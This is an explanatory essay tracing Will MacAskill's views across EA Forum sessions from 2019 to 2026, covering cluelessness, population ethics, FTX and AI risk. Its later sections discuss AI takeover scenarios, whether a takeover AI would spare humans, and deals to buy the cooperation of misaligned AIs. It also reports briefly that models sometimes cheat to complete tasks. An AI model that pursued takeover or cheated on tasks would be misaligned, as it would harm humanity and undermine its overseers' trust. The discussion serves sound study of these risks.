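By 2021 MacAskill was closer to Shulman's side. In *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, he and Greaves take no position on whether credences may be imprecise, but argue that no plausible amount of imprecision defeats their case. They ask what someone would have to believe for spending on AI safety to do less good than spending on bednets. It would be enough to believe, for example, that the future will contain only 10<sup>14</sup> people, that the chance of an AI catastrophe is 0.001%, and that a billion dollars would remove only 0.001% of that risk. A billion dollars would then save 10,000 lives in expectation, or 0.001 lives per $100. MacAskill and Greaves consider these assumptions unreasonable, and doubt that any reasonable range of credences would include them.

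This calculation is about the size of the benefit, but Jane doesn't know whether there is a benefit at all. The authors respond to that doubt only by saying it would be too pessimistic to think AI safety work is as likely to backfire as to succeed. They name a different worry as one of the most likely ways for their argument to fail: it may give too much weight to tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

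Philosophers had been debating precise credences since well before the thread. In *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp*, Elga (2010) uses a series of bets to argue that perfectly rational people always have them. For example, one bet loses $10 if an event happens and wins $11 if it doesn't, and a second does the reverse. Someone whose credence is 40% to 60% may reject each bet in turn, and so miss a certain profit of $1. On the other side, Mogensen (2020), in *Maximal Cluelessness*, argues that many of effective altruists' priority rankings conflict with the maximality rule, which forbids an option only if some alternative is better on every credence. With two options, this rule gives the same answers as MacAskill's Liberal one.

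*Bracketing Cluelessness* (Kollin, Clifton and colleagues, 2025) developed formal theories close to pseudodominance. In one of its examples, a donor chooses between malaria nets, worth 10 units to a child today, and granting a sick child's wish, worth 1. The nets may also lead to population growth that depletes natural resources. The probability of depletion is anywhere from 30% to 80% with the nets and 30% with the wish. Depletion is worth −100 units to future generations, and avoiding it is worth 50. The nets' total expected value therefore ranges from −60 to +15, while the wish's is 6, so neither is clearly better. "Bracketing" sets aside the effects on future generations because the donor is clueless about them, which leaves the nets ahead by 10 units to 1.

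However, setting people aside one at a time can lead to a mistake. Suppose option A gives 1 unit to Ann and 10 to either Bob or Cem, while option B gives 20 to whichever man A leaves out. No one has any idea which man that is. B is better in total, by 20 to 11. But it is unclear which option is better for Bob, and likewise for Cem, so setting both aside leaves only Ann, who does better under A. Kollin and colleagues therefore prefer a version based on the largest groups for which the comparison is clear. If Ann, Bob and Cem stood for three successive periods, MacAskill's principle would avoid the mistake by not ranking the options, since B is clearly better over the last two periods taken together.

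All these theories can also rank options in a circle. A might clearly beat B this decade, B clearly beat C in the next, and C clearly beat A in the one after, with all other comparisons unclear. Kollin and colleagues accept this, and show that a version for sequences of choices stops people from making a series of trades that leaves them with something worse. They conclude that bracketing favours work on the near term, and that Greaves and MacAskill were too confident. Work on big risks can backfire, for example when research meant to prevent pandemics helps someone build a bioweapon.

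In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues against always having a precise best guess, because choosing one number over many others can be arbitrary. In *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni (2026) also answers Shulman directly, arguing that to say precise credences lead to "better decisions" already assumes a precise standard for judging decisions. This seems right about the far future, where no one can check the results, but less convincing about questions like whether a job speeds up AI, where forecasters have some track record.

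The EA Forum then ran an essay competition on DiGiovanni's argument. *Announcing* (Tremlett and Aldred 2026) offered up to $50,000 for a decisive critique or an original solution. *Results* (Aldred and Tremlett 2026) reports that the competition drew 76 essays and that the judges awarded smaller prizes but not the large one, because no essay had significantly changed their minds. This is weak evidence that the argument is sound, since the judges were DiGiovanni, Mogensen and Jesse Clifton, who co-wrote the bracketing paper.

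One prizewinner, Magnus Vinding, proposed comparing the midpoints of the ranges, which is close to what Shulman had in mind. This gives no preference for Jane's original range, but it favours the job at 35% to 55%. Clifton objected that in practice the ends of such ranges are hopelessly fuzzy, so the midpoints will be too. Another winner, *Bottom-Up Bracketing* (Impartial Partially, 2026), defended setting people aside one by one, on the grounds that reasons to help come from individuals, not groups. DiGiovanni found this fairly persuasive but doubted that it would guide action, because malaria nets seem good for some people in the far future and bad for others.

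### Population ethics and the long reflection

In population ethics, MacAskill found the total view most credible. It ranks populations by adding up everyone's wellbeing. He thought the best objection to it was the very repugnant conclusion, and he offered no answer to that objection. The total view implies that a population of *N* people in pure bliss, however large *N* is, is worse than one with 10<sup>100</sup> × *N* people "living in utter hell" and enough people whose lives are barely worth living. If bliss is worth 100, hell −100 and a barely good life 0.01, "enough" is about 10<sup>104</sup> barely good lives for each blissful one.

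Longtermism depends less on the total view than one might expect. *The Case for Strong Longtermism* accepts that preventing extinction may be a top priority only on the total view and similar views, which count the absence of future happy people as a great loss. But if AI could lock in a bad future for a civilisation that survives anyway, improving that future is good on almost any view. The same is true of many other trajectory changes.

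The same questioner asked about several conservative ideas. MacAskill believed people's values are unlikely to converge. He also distrusted really major, rapid social change, because he thought the world was going fairly well overall and that even factory farming could end without a revolution.

Wei Dai asked how likely the "long reflection" was to happen by default, how likely it was to turn out well, and what would help. The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, safe from immediate catastrophe, works out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. Dai added that he had heard MacAskill's and Ord's forthcoming books would both discuss it. The thread contains no answer. It would have been useful to know how MacAskill thought such a period could succeed if values don't converge.

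### Deference, symbolic wins and the movement's image

A reader asked whether the movement had a problem with "hero worship", including of MacAskill himself. He said people deferred too much, especially on big-picture questions that depend heavily on priors. Until about a year earlier he had done so too, as with Ord's estimate of existential risk. He saw three bad effects:

- Catchy ideas spread further than boring ones.
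- Too few people test the movement's ideas or weigh in on them independently.
- People overreact to simple messages. Some heard that 80,000 Hours thought everyone should earn to give, and others that it thought no one should. (In 2015 he had recommended about 15%.)

As a remedy, MacAskill suggested that more researchers write up their views, even briefly, and that the movement promote less well-known people with good arguments, such as Phil Trammell and Ben Garfinkel. Trammell thanked him but reminded everyone that MacAskill's endorsement didn't make their arguments good.

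MacAskill also noticed a double standard: effective altruists readily criticised careful research from outside the movement, but put a lot of weight on ideas from inside it that had never been through anything like peer review. He wanted readers to check more of these ideas, and most of all to study whether civilisation would recover from a disaster that killed 90% or even 99.9% of people. One argument that it would recover is that 0.1% of the population is still about 7 million people, roughly as many as lived before farming, and they would inherit knowledge and tools.

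When asked what Forum readers were most likely wrong about, he suggested that they undervalued small, symbolic victories. His example was Henry Spira, an animal rights activist who campaigned against experiments on mutilated cats at the American Museum of Natural History. The campaign directly helped about a dozen cats, but it was the animal liberation movement's first real win and gave the movement great momentum. Michael Wiebe replied that people remember the symbolic acts that worked and forget the many that went nowhere. No one estimated the average impact of symbolic protests, but Shulman answered a similar worry about election campaigns by counting all of them. Campaigns in the United States together cost only a few billion dollars a year, so he thought their average impact per dollar was still large.

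MacAskill was happy with the movement overall, and noted that it had had no massive public relations crises. But he wished its founders had thought more about its culture early on. Ideally, he said, about 10% of people who met effective altruists would want to join, the other 90% would find them nice but nerdy, and almost no one would think they were jerks. He thought the Quakers did well by this standard, and wanted the movement to avoid becoming like the New Atheists, the outspoken critics of religion of the 2000s. He said some outsiders experienced effective altruists as intellectually arrogant or unwelcoming, for instance as dropping anyone who wasn't useful to them, but stressed that he was not describing the movement in general.

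MacAskill listed three threats that could permanently limit effective altruism: its name could become toxic, it could suffer a public relations disaster, especially one involving its leaders, or it could slowly lose momentum and go out of fashion. The second happened in 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder was one of the movement's main donors, collapsed.

### Admitted mistakes

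MacAskill said he had made a "huge number" of mistakes in the early days. He considered poor communication with GiveWell a huge one, and thought it could have prevented a unified movement from ever forming. He also said it was short-sighted of 80,000 Hours to campaign for earning to give in its early days.

He said his main recent mistake was becoming chief executive of the Centre for Effective Altruism in 2016. He thought the job needed someone fully committed for at least five years, but he had always meant to do it only for a transitional period, and people outside the organisation weren't properly told this. He had also just started a demanding teaching post at Oxford and was still promoting *Doing Good Better*, which together felt like another one and a half full-time jobs. In retrospect, he thought he should have helped with strategy and run a proper search for someone else. The centre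 was still dealing with the consequences in 2019, when it was choosing between two candidates for chief executive. He blamed his habit of starting new projects too impulsively, which he said he had since worked on.

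## The sessions from 2020 on: alignment, shorter AI timelines and a wider list of AI problems

MacAskill soon softened his 2019 scepticism about an AI takeoff. In *Q&A with Will MacAskill*, a live session at an online conference in 2020, he said he had become somewhat more sympathetic to the idea that economic growth could speed up this century, from about 3% a year to 5%, 10% or more. At 10%, the economy would double about every seven years, far more slowly than the six-month doubling in his 2019 example.

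He had also become less worried about extinction, because the more he looked into it, the harder it seemed to kill everybody. He now counted AI under trajectory change, because an AI that took over would still build an enormous civilisation, and the question was how good that civilisation would be. In 2026 he used the same argument to defend a very low estimate of extinction risk.

### The 2022 thread

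MacAskill opened his next AMA on the EA Forum on 16 August 2022, the day *What We Owe The Future* came out. One reader had heard him sound fairly optimistic on a podcast about building aligned AI, and asked why. He warned that he could not do the question justice, and gave four reasons:

1. AI itself, such as language models, will help a lot with safety work.
2. Society is very cautious about new technology, and governments are happy to slow it down.
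3. An extremely fast takeoff and AGI in the very near future are both possible, but he was comparatively sceptical of them. He therefore expected a major response from society as AGI came closer.
4. He had not found the arguments that alignment is extremely hard convincing. He recommended Ben Garfinkel's review of a report on AI risk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith.

The second reason depends on the third, since even a cautious society needs time to react. The first holds only if developers can trust the AI that does the safety work, and much of alignment research is meant to establish that trust. MacAskill gave no probability in this answer, but said that much of the risk lay in the fast and near-term scenarios.

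He added that he was not saying "it's all fine", but that he was certainly not on the "death with dignity" train. The phrase comes from an April 2022 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who thought humanity would almost certainly fail to solve alignment, and that people should work to improve the tiny odds of survival so that they would die with more dignity. MacAskill and Yudkowsky disagreed more about the size of the danger than about its source. Around the launch of the book, MacAskill wrote elsewhere on the Forum that he thought AI accounted for the large majority of existential risk.

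Readers could easily miss this, because the book does not rank its recommendations. Alexander Berger, who helped run the large funder Open Philanthropy, raised the point, and MacAskill agreed that the book was less helpful to effective altruists as a result. Most of its chapters respond to the view that it is crazy to claim we can improve the long-term future at all. He said that explaining what should come first would take several more books, including one on AI risk alone, and that they would date faster. A version for effective altruists would have had far more on AI and priorities, and more rough calculations.

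Another reader asked whether he saw himself as a representative of longtermism or as an independent scholar. He said he spoke only for himself, and worried that talking about representatives would entrench the idea of a single "EA view". But he knew that many people would take his words as the movement's position. He did not know how to handle this, so he decided case by case and asked for advice.

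MacAskill said that some critics were well worth engaging with, such as the philosopher Kieran Setiya, who had reviewed the book. When criticism clearly misrepresented his views, he often thought it best not to reply. The questioner asked to whom the misrepresentation would be clear, since readers who know longtermism only from a hostile article can't tell that it is unfair and may take silence as an admission. The questioner wanted someone to answer Émile Torres, a persistent critic, in the outlets where Torres published. MacAskill did not respond to this.

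He also didn't answer a reader who asked why he had rejected, on a podcast, the argument that slower technological growth would be better because it would let moral and political thinking catch up. His later work on AI starts from a very similar worry.

### FTX, and a change of mind about timelines

FTX collapsed in November 2022, and it emerged that its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, and several colleagues had misused customers' money. MacAskill had publicly praised Bankman-Fried, and Forum readers had many questions for him. He explained in *William_MacAskill's Quick takes*, a page of his short posts, that he was not yet answering them because of an independent investigation commissioned by Effective Ventures, the charity on whose board he sat. The firm running it strongly preferred that he publish nothing about past events until it finished. He did say that he had not known about the misuse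 of funds and wished he had been far less trusting. He left the board in 2023 and planned to distance himself from the idea that he was "the face of" effective altruism. He later discussed FTX at more length on the Forum and on podcasts.

By early 2024, MacAskill's short posts were mostly about AI. He wrote that the world "might well" see explosive growth in technology within a decade, with centuries of progress in months or years, and gave recent advances in AI and economic modelling as his reasons. In 2019 he had put the chance of a medium or fast takeoff over the next century below 10%.

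He thought that even if alignment succeeded, humanity would face many decisions that are hard to reverse, which he called Grand Challenges. They include what rights to give digital beings, who controls an automated army and how to divide up resources in space. He asked readers to imagine 11th-century Europe going through the next thousand years of inventions and ideas in a few years. He considered these challenges about as important as alignment, not dramatically less tractable and much more neglected, so extra work on them would probably do more good than extra work on alignment. He had come to share the fear behind the argument he rejected in 2022, but he did not strictly contradict himself, because that argument was about ordinary growth over centuries.

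MacAskill acknowledged an error about timelines in a later Forum thread. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky charged that Open Philanthropy and "Oxford EA" had held bad views on AI and let those views control funding. His examples were Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, which put the median date for AGI 30 years away, and Carlsmith's report, which estimated the risk at about 5%. In a reply posted by Christmas 2025, MacAskill offered Toby Ord as a counterexample. In 2017 Ord's median for AGI had been 15 years away, which MacAskill thought had held up pretty well. MacAskill also wrote, "I think I was wrong in my views on timelines then", and asked people not to treat him as a stand-in for everyone at Oxford.

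In 2017, another commenter had asked eight people, many of them well-known staff of the Future of Humanity Institute, when they expected AGI. Their median dates ranged from 2024 to 2079, with 2034 in the middle. These forecasts are good evidence against the charge that Oxford researchers all expected AGI to be far off. But Yudkowsky had asked for evidence that those with shorter timelines had a say over funding, and the forecasts don't show that.

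### The 2025 symposium

Unlike a solo AMA, the symposium of 17 March 2025 was a discussion MacAskill shared with four other invited guests: Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker; Michael St Jules, an independent researcher; Andreas Mogensen, a philosopher; and Greg Colbourn, a donor who campaigns for a global halt to advanced AI development.

Tremlett asked them to debate whether, on the margin, it is better to reduce the chance of "our extinction" than to increase the value of futures in which "we" survive. "We" meant all intelligent life that originates on Earth. MacAskill pointed out that, under this definition, "we" survive even if AI kills every human and goes on to build a civilisation of its own. Most work on AI safety would then count as improving futures in which "we" survive, though people usually describe it as preventing extinction.

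One user observed that far more people want to prevent extinction than want to improve the distant future, which makes extinction work easier but work on the distant future more neglected. MacAskill thought the neglect mattered more. He repeated his 2019 point that avoiding a catastrophe is worth trillions of dollars to Americans, based on the value the US government puts on a life. He expected some of that concern to turn into action as the dangers became clearer. By contrast, almost no one wants to pay for resources outside the solar system to be put to their best use.

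He also thought such work might prove easier than it looks. Ten years earlier, he had been very sceptical that anyone could make progress on preventing AI takeover, and there had been almost nothing to fund. He now said he had been wrong, since there were dozens of great organisations to support.

Two readers, one of them Tremlett, doubted that the government's value of a life is relevant to extinction, because officials use it for much smaller decisions. This is a fair criticism of the estimate, but it hardly affects the comparison, since even 1% of the estimate would be far more than anyone is likely to offer for the good use of distant stars.

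Mogensen raised the harder problem that extinction is permanent, while the effects of efforts to improve values and institutions tend to fade over time. MacAskill replied that values could become permanent too, and that he thought such a lock-in was quite a bit more likely this century than extinction. AGI could enforce a set of institutions forever, perhaps under rulers it had made immortal, or whoever settled a star system first might be able to defend it indefinitely. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely.

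St Jules did not think creating extra happy people makes the world better, but wanted to make things go well for whoever will exist. MacAskill objected that our actions change who will exist and so don't benefit those people, an objection he had also made to reparations in 2015. St Jules answered that on some views it is still better for a person with a good life to exist than for a different person with a worse one.

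The guests also discussed how much value the future could hold. MacAskill described a "Common-sense Eutopia", in which a large population lives happily, freely and at peace, but never leaves the solar system and dies out with the Sun. Humanity could in principle reach about 10<sup>22</sup> stars. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 1 in 10<sup>22</sup> chance of an ideal society around all of those stars, with extinction otherwise, would be about as good as a guaranteed Eutopia, which he found wild. He was also reluctant to swap Eutopia for a 10% chance of one 20 times as large, although on that view the gamble is worth twice as much. He thought the alternative views, on which each further gain counts for less, also had serious problems, and said he had no positive view he was excited about.

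If Eutopia is already close to the best possible future, survival might secure most of what is at stake. John instead expected a spacefaring civilisation to achieve only 0.0001% of the possible value. On that assumption, adding one percentage point to the chance of using 1% of the universe well is worth 100 times as much as preventing extinction. MacAskill replied that John should consider that other people might come to share the right values, or that people with different values might trade. John granted that this made him a bit less pessimistic. But MacAskill was himself fairly sceptical that people would converge on the correct moral views after AGI, and said nobody should rely on it.

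Colbourn thought all this was irrelevant. He put the chance of superintelligence within five years above 70%, and the chance that it would then kill everyone at about 90%, for a combined chance above 60%. He also said no one had shown that aligning a superintelligence was possible. Another user asked John and MacAskill to respond. John said the chance of success this century was large but below 50%. MacAskill did not answer.

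MacAskill did question Colbourn's assumption that a single AI would take over and that it would not be conscious. He was at least 80% confident that there would be many conscious AIs if AI took over. Colbourn asked why and again got no answer from him. Tremlett said that a world with no humans and only non-conscious AIs was meant to count as extinction, so if MacAskill is wrong about consciousness, an AI takeover could be an extinction even by the debate's definition.

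### Under 1% and over 50%

When a user in the symposium put the chance of literal extinction this century well below 1%, MacAskill suggested asking instead how likely this century is to bring a point of no return. In his example, a disaster kills humans and most other mammals, and no species capable of technology ever evolves again. He put the chance of this at 1% to 5%.

He gave a lower figure a year later. Hutchinson (2026), in *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?*, had noticed longtermists turning to problems such as extreme concentrations of power. Hutchinson found this puzzling because human extinction clearly affects the future forever, while the effects of most other attempts to change the distant future fade within years or centuries.

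MacAskill replied on 20 May that AI safety mostly isn't about extinction in the relevant sense. He argued that if AI disempowers humanity, the human species probably survives, and the AI spreads to the stars in almost every case. If a pandemic kills everyone, another species capable of technology probably evolves while Earth is still habitable. He therefore gave a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops Earth-originating life from ever reaching the stars. He gave a more than 50% chance of an event by then that "meaningfully affects" the long-term value of civilisation. He said cluelessness makes it less likely that anyone can predict whether such an event is good or bad, but not by enough to change the conclusion.

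In 2019 MacAskill had also said "below 1%", but about total existential risk this century. The new figure excludes nearly all AI takeovers and is compatible with a considerable risk of human extinction. In the symposium he had put the chance of another technological species evolving after a pandemic at between 50% and 90%. At 50%, a 2% risk of everyone dying in a pandemic would add 1 percentage point to the total, while at 90% it would take a 10% risk to add as much. Mogensen had doubted that a technological culture like ours would evolve again, and if he is right, nearly all of the pandemic risk counts toward the total.

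The figure above 50% includes changes for the better and changes well short of catastrophe, so it is not an estimate of existential risk either. For comparison, 59 leaders and thinkers invited to a summit on existential risk in February 2026 gave a median estimate of 25% for the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100.

Several readers doubted that humans would survive a takeover by AI. MacAskill answered on 26 May that he was more than 50% confident, and maybe 80% or more, that humans would last beyond 2100 even if AI took over. Today's civilisation uses about one part in 10 trillion of the solar system's resources, so he argued that humans would survive if just a few AIs had a slight wish to keep some of them around. Those AIs might be nostalgic, or want to keep a promise or study people.

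This argument works well for an AI that has already taken over. During a takeover, humans could still switch it off or build a rival, so by sparing them it might risk losing far more than their share of resources. Another reader, Linch, expected a takeover to kill either fewer than 5% of people or more than 95%, with little in between.

MacAskill also told Hutchinson that the shift was partly a correction. He guessed that effective altruists and the AI safety community still put 10 to 100 times as much money and labour into AI safety as into preventing a small group from seizing power with AI. He cited a survey he had run at the February summit as evidence that priorities were changing, but it had only 16 respondents, and he warned that they were probably not typical even of the attendees.

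He had asked them where a highly capable person should work. AI-enabled concentration of human power came first, and misaligned power-seeking AI second. Governance after AGI tied for third with AI's effect on how people reason, coordinate and make decisions. Biological risks were fifth, followed by AI character, AI wellbeing and rights, acausal trade (cooperation between agents who can't communicate but can reason about each other) and space governance. A single survey can't show a change over time, but most longtermists in 2019 would probably have been surprised to see biological risks in fifth place.

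MacAskill ranks AI character much higher. In *Will MacAskill on why AI character matters even more than you think*, Wiblin (2026) interviewed him about the personality and dispositions that companies give their models. MacAskill compared this to choosing the character of the entire world's workforce, and noted that a handful of people make the choice. He wanted models to have some broadly shared prosocial drives, but not to promote a particular moral view.

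He also proposed making deals with AIs that may be misaligned. Suppose an AI has a 50% chance of taking over a world economy worth a quadrillion dollars. If it values every dollar equally, only an offer above $500 trillion would persuade it to cooperate. If it instead values money logarithmically, and would keep $1 million after a failed attempt, it would value about $32 billion for certain as much as the gamble. MacAskill therefore wants developers to train AIs to be averse to risk. The AI would also have to believe that people will pay and that the offer isn't a test. He acknowledged both difficulties but thought people could overcome them to a significant degree.

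Seven years on, MacAskill's 2019 forecasts have a mixed record. He was wrong to expect narrow AI tools, since people now use the same models for coding, therapy and political advice. He told Wiblin that ChatGPT had helped him formalise parts of a new theory in population ethics that were beyond his mathematical training. His expectation of gradual progress has been more accurate. Hutchinson describes progress so far as continuous and "medium-fast". The claim that new technology is safe by default looks weaker. Hutchinson notes that models sometimes cheat to complete a task and that the US federal government seems unusually opposed to AI safety legislation. No existential catastrophe has happened, but seven years without one are likely whether the risk for the century is 1% or 20%. The takeoff forecast is still unresolved because it covers a hundred years, but MacAskill no longer seems to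 believe it.
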